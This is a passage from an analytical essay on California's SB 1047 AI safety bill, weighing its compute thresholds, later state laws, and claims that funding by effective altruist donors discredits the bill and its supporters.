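These projections are of notable models, and a large developer may release several, so 30 models would mean fewer than 30 regulated developers. Epoch AI also did not account for a cost floor, which would have exempted some of the cheaper models from the amended bill.

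Even so, the projections support Chau's criticism of a fixed FLOP threshold. In Epoch AI's middle scenario, the compute used for the largest training run grows 4.6-fold each year. By 2030, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would have used less than a thousandth of the compute of the largest. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to raise such thresholds over time or cope with a large number of models above them.

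### What later laws did

After Newsom's veto, lawmakers in California and New York kept the 10^26 FLOP threshold but also considered company size. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, places its main duties on developers that train models above that threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish their safety protocols. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Smaller developers of frontier models need to disclose only high-level safety details, according to *California lawmakers pass AI safety bill SB 53*.

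New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, was closer to the amended SB 1047. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million of computing, if their developer had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. It also covered models made by distillation (training on another model's outputs) if this cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that adopted California's $500 million revenue test.

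A revenue test addresses Chau's concern about start-ups more directly than any compute threshold, because a small company does not cross it when chips get cheaper. For someone with Mowshowitz's concerns, the disadvantage is that a well-funded company with few customers can train a very powerful model and still avoid most of the duties.

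## Does funding by effective altruist donors discredit the bill?

Chau also attacked SB 1047 over its supporters' funding. The Center for AI Safety was a co-sponsor, which in California means an outside group that helps draft and promote a bill. In his June 2024 essay in From the New World, Chau called the center "SBF-funded" and an "extremist organization." SBF is Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whom a jury had convicted of fraud in 2023. Chau warned that an "extreme ideology" was about to capture California with money from Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

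The Center received money from both men. The funding gave legislators a reason to check the Center's claims, but it was not evidence against anything in the bill. The bill's opponents also had wealthy backers.

### Who paid the Center for AI Safety?

FTX sent the Center a reported $6.5 million between May and September 2022, while Bankman-Fried was still running the company. FTX went bankrupt that November. Its new managers asked the Center for records of the payments and told a court in October 2023 that it had refused, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*.

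It is unclear whether the Center gave any of this money back. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about FTX grant recipients in general, explains that FTX had until November 2024 to sue them. After that, a recipient was probably safe unless FTX had already sued it or it had agreed to extend the deadline.

Moskovitz gave more, and for longer. His money came through Open Philanthropy, which recommends grants, and Good Ventures, the foundation that pays many of them. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* (2022) records the first grant, $5.16 million for general support in November 2022, the month FTX collapsed. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* (2023) describes the next $1.43 million, which was for a philosophy fellowship, a workshop and competition prizes. Good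 Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* (2023) lists another $4.03 million in April 2023.

The last of the four grants was an "exit grant" of $1.87 million in October 2023, which brought the total to about $12.5 million. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)* (2023) says the grant would cover roughly a year of the Center's operations. Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz funds, was therefore ending its support, but its money was due to last until about October 2024, just after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Bankman-Fried's payments had stopped about 17 months before Wiener introduced the bill. Chau had a much better case about Moskovitz than about Bankman-Fried, but he attached Bankman-Fried's initials to the Center's name.

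The Center also depended heavily on Good Ventures. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a summary of tax filings, lists $13.0 million in grants from nine grantmakers in 2023 and 2024, about 70 percent of it from Good Ventures. OpenAI's nonprofit, one of the smaller donors, gave $333,333 in 2024, the year OpenAI came out against SB 1047. That is a small share of the Center's income, but it is at least one case where the Center took a donor's money and fought for a bill the donor's company opposed.

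None of these figures shows how much was spent on SB 1047. The Center has a separate advocacy arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, and Cause IQ lists the Fund's total revenue for 2023 as $718,870. Most of the donors' millions went to an organization that also did research and trained researchers. But a research grant can free up other money for lobbying, so its stated purpose is only a rough guide to what it paid for.

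### Who else was behind the bill?

The bill had three co-sponsors, but Chau's essay mentions only one. The other two were Encode Justice, a youth group started by teenagers that campaigns on AI, and Economic Security Project Action, the nonprofit that proposed CalCompute. Scott Alexander describes both in his Astral Codex Ten account of the campaign, written after the veto. He jokes that Economic Security Project Action "isn't part of our conspiracy" and says that somebody apparently made a deal to combine its wish list with the AI safety groups' proposals.

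Alexander's account partly supports Chau. Alexander writes that a former girlfriend of his explained AI risk to a state senator, who took it seriously and later looked for ways to help. He also cites a *New York Times* report that Wiener got the idea for the bill at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology. So people worried about AI catastrophe did help bring the bill about, but they did it by persuading a senator, which is how many bills begin. Alexander's account mentions no donors, but he relied largely on anonymous supporters of SB 1047, who had little reason to dwell on them.

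If an unpopular ideology had captured the legislature, we would also expect voters to dislike the bill. Opponents published a poll that Alexander considered badly biased. The two sides then agreed on neutral wording for another, in which Californians supported the bill by 62 percent to 25. Presumably few respondents knew the bill in detail, but their support doesn't fit well with the claim of capture.

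### Did Mowshowitz answer the charge?

Mowshowitz does not seem to have answered Chau or AFTF on funding, during the campaign or since, but he did respond to a similar complaint about ideology. In August 2024 *The Economist* opposed SB 1047 and called belief in an AI catastrophe "quasi-religious." Mowshowitz objected that the magazine had used the label to dismiss the bill without giving an argument. The same objection applies to Chau's phrase "extreme ideology," although Chau, unlike the magazine, also discussed the bill's provisions at length.

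Mowshowitz made his own accusation about money that month, when he blamed much of the opposition on a well-funded disinformation campaign by a16z and others. But he had spent months going through the false claims one at a time, so his case did not depend on who had paid for them.

### What can funding show?

Chau infers the bill's purpose from the Center's beliefs. He writes that the Center thinks AI research will probably lead to human extinction, and "consequently, the bill is designed to harm AI research itself." This does not follow, because someone who fears extinction might want to stop AI research, or might instead want developers to test whether their largest models could help with biological weapons, as SB 1047 called for.

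Money can still be a reason for suspicion, most obviously when someone stands to profit from a law. Chau objected to what Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried believed, and did not accuse them of standing to profit. Other critics did accuse Dan Hendrycks of this, since he founded the Center and held a stake in Gray Swan, an AI safety company. This was a fair point to raise, because a law requiring safety tests might have brought such a company more business. Hendrycks gave up the stake. Alexander first wrote that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million in equity, then corrected himself to say that the Gray Swan stake was worth far less and that the $20 million was xAI equity Hendrycks says he turned down.

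Funding can also make support look broader than it is. If five groups write to a legislator in favor of a bill and one foundation pays for all of them, the legislator has heard from fewer than five independent voices. The Center's reliance on Good Ventures matters for this reason. But SB 1047 also had supporters with quite different motives, including Elon Musk and SAG-AFTRA, the Hollywood actors' union. Dean Ball complained that the actors who joined the campaign knew little about catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI. If so, they are unlikely to have been a front for effective altruists.

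Neither kind of suspicion can show that a provision is bad. Chau found the gap in the derivative-model definition by reading the text, and it would have been just as serious if the Center had received no funding. Legislators then fixed it while the co-sponsors and donors stayed the same.

Chau could have made a stronger argument about the discretion given to the Frontier Model Division's staff. He wrote that the bill would hand control to "unelected decels," meaning people who want to slow AI down. The staff would have had wide discretion over guidance, and their beliefs would have affected how they used it. If the state had hired mainly from groups that shared one donor and one outlook, developers would have had reason to worry. But this was a guess about future hiring, and the best remedy was to limit the division's powers, which the August amendments did.

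### The money against the bill

OpenAI, Meta, Google, a16z and several prominent technology investors opposed SB 1047. Alexander thinks the investors' influence on Governor Newsom explains the veto better than Newsom's stated reasons do. He singles out Ron Conway, a close ally of Newsom's who gave $200,000 to help him survive a 2021 recall election and apparently lobbied against the bill. Alexander also quotes an article about Fei-Fei Li, who wrote an op-ed against SB 1047 that the bill's opponents in Congress cited. The op-ed did not mention that Li had founded a billion-dollar AI start-up with backing from a16z.

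Li should have disclosed her company's tie to an investor that was campaigning against the bill. Her argument about open models still needs an answer. Alexander's case about Conway has the same weakness as Chau's about Moskovitz. Alexander partly admits that Conway has some AI investments, but no more than many other people, and may simply favor innovation.

Share prices weaken arguments on both sides. Alexander points out that Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5 percent on average after the veto, the same as the NASDAQ index, though prediction markets had given the bill a 33 percent chance the day before. He takes this as a sign that SB 1047 would not have damaged the industry. But if the big companies had so little at stake, it is harder to believe that they opposed the bill to protect their profits. Start-ups and their investors may have had more to lose, and the share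 prices of large listed companies are a poor measure of that.

AFTF's funding is harder to check, because American law does not require a 501(c)(4) nonprofit to name its donors publicly. (The same is true of the Center's advocacy arm.) One AFTF board member, Guillaume Verdon, runs a company that makes AI hardware and could lose business if regulation slowed AI development. That shouldn't count heavily against AFTF, although it would by the standard Chau applied to the Center. The group's arguments can be checked against the text of the bill, which shows that AFTF's claim about "police powers" was false and that Chau's point about derivative models was right.

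### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

By late 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI and crypto czar, was making a much larger version of Chau's charge. He wrote on X that a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" had produced public distrust of AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces the figure to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of organizations concerned with existential risk from AI. Weiss-Blatt found that much of their money came from a few donors, including Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and that Open Philanthropy was by far the largest donor.

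Weiss-Blatt's work is good evidence that funding for this field is concentrated, but it does not show that the funding created the public's distrust. The $1 billion covers efforts to study or reduce the risk, including technical research, so it was not a publicity budget. Sacks cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 percent in the United States. But the two countries differ in many other ways, including their media and job markets.

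Roytburg's article includes two replies to Sacks, neither addressed to Chau. Open Philanthropy said that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed "some unprecedented risks." That is milder than the view Chau attributes to donors, who he says expect AI research to end in extinction. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, argued that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. This suggests that donors have not bought the public's opinions. Adelstein added that a risk does not become less serious because some wealthy people believe in it.

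The charge has kept growing. *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026), a *Stanford Review* article, alleges that effective altruists planned a campaign through political committees, charities and advocacy groups to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. In September 2026, the newsletter Obsolete answered such claims in general, after a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, with a warning that AI could kill everyone, drew over 100 million views on X in a day. It argued that no fake grassroots campaign could do that, or "the AI industry would have a much better image." A popular post can still have organized help, but the point about the industry is a good one, because the industry has certainly tried to improve its image.

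Leading the Future, which opposes AI regulation, is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections. It started in 2025 with more than $100 million from a16z, Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the super PAC was struggling with voters who wanted regulation and had reported no new donations for a quarter, while committees on the safety side had become a major source of campaign money. The safety movement's donors are therefore more politically important than they were when Chau wrote about them, and reporters have more reason to look into them.

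### Chau's claim about the *Guardian*

Chau raised the subject again around 1 September 2026, posting that effective altruist donors had paid all six participants in a *Guardian* article, including the journalist and the publisher. It is unclear which article he meant, and none of the people he accused seems to have answered publicly, so his count is unconfirmed.

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters at news organizations, including the *Guardian*, and pays their salaries. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that the money comes from four funders with close ties to effective altruism, including Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. Tarbell says it keeps "a strict firewall" between its funding and what its fellows write. Stephen Downes, a Canadian blogger, replies that Tarbell has already used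 its influence in choosing the fellows. He is right that a firewall cannot undo that choice, but it can still stop a donor from killing a story.

The *Guardian* does tell readers about some of its charitable funding. InPublishing reports that the paper credits theguardian.org, an independent nonprofit, with supporting Reworked, a different series about AI and work. Anyone checking a claim like Chau's would also need to know who funded the nonprofit.

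If Chau's count is correct, the *Guardian* should have told its readers that the six people had related funding, because readers might otherwise have assumed their opinions were independent. But donors who worry about AI tend to fund people who already share that worry, so the payments would not show that anyone had changed their mind for money.
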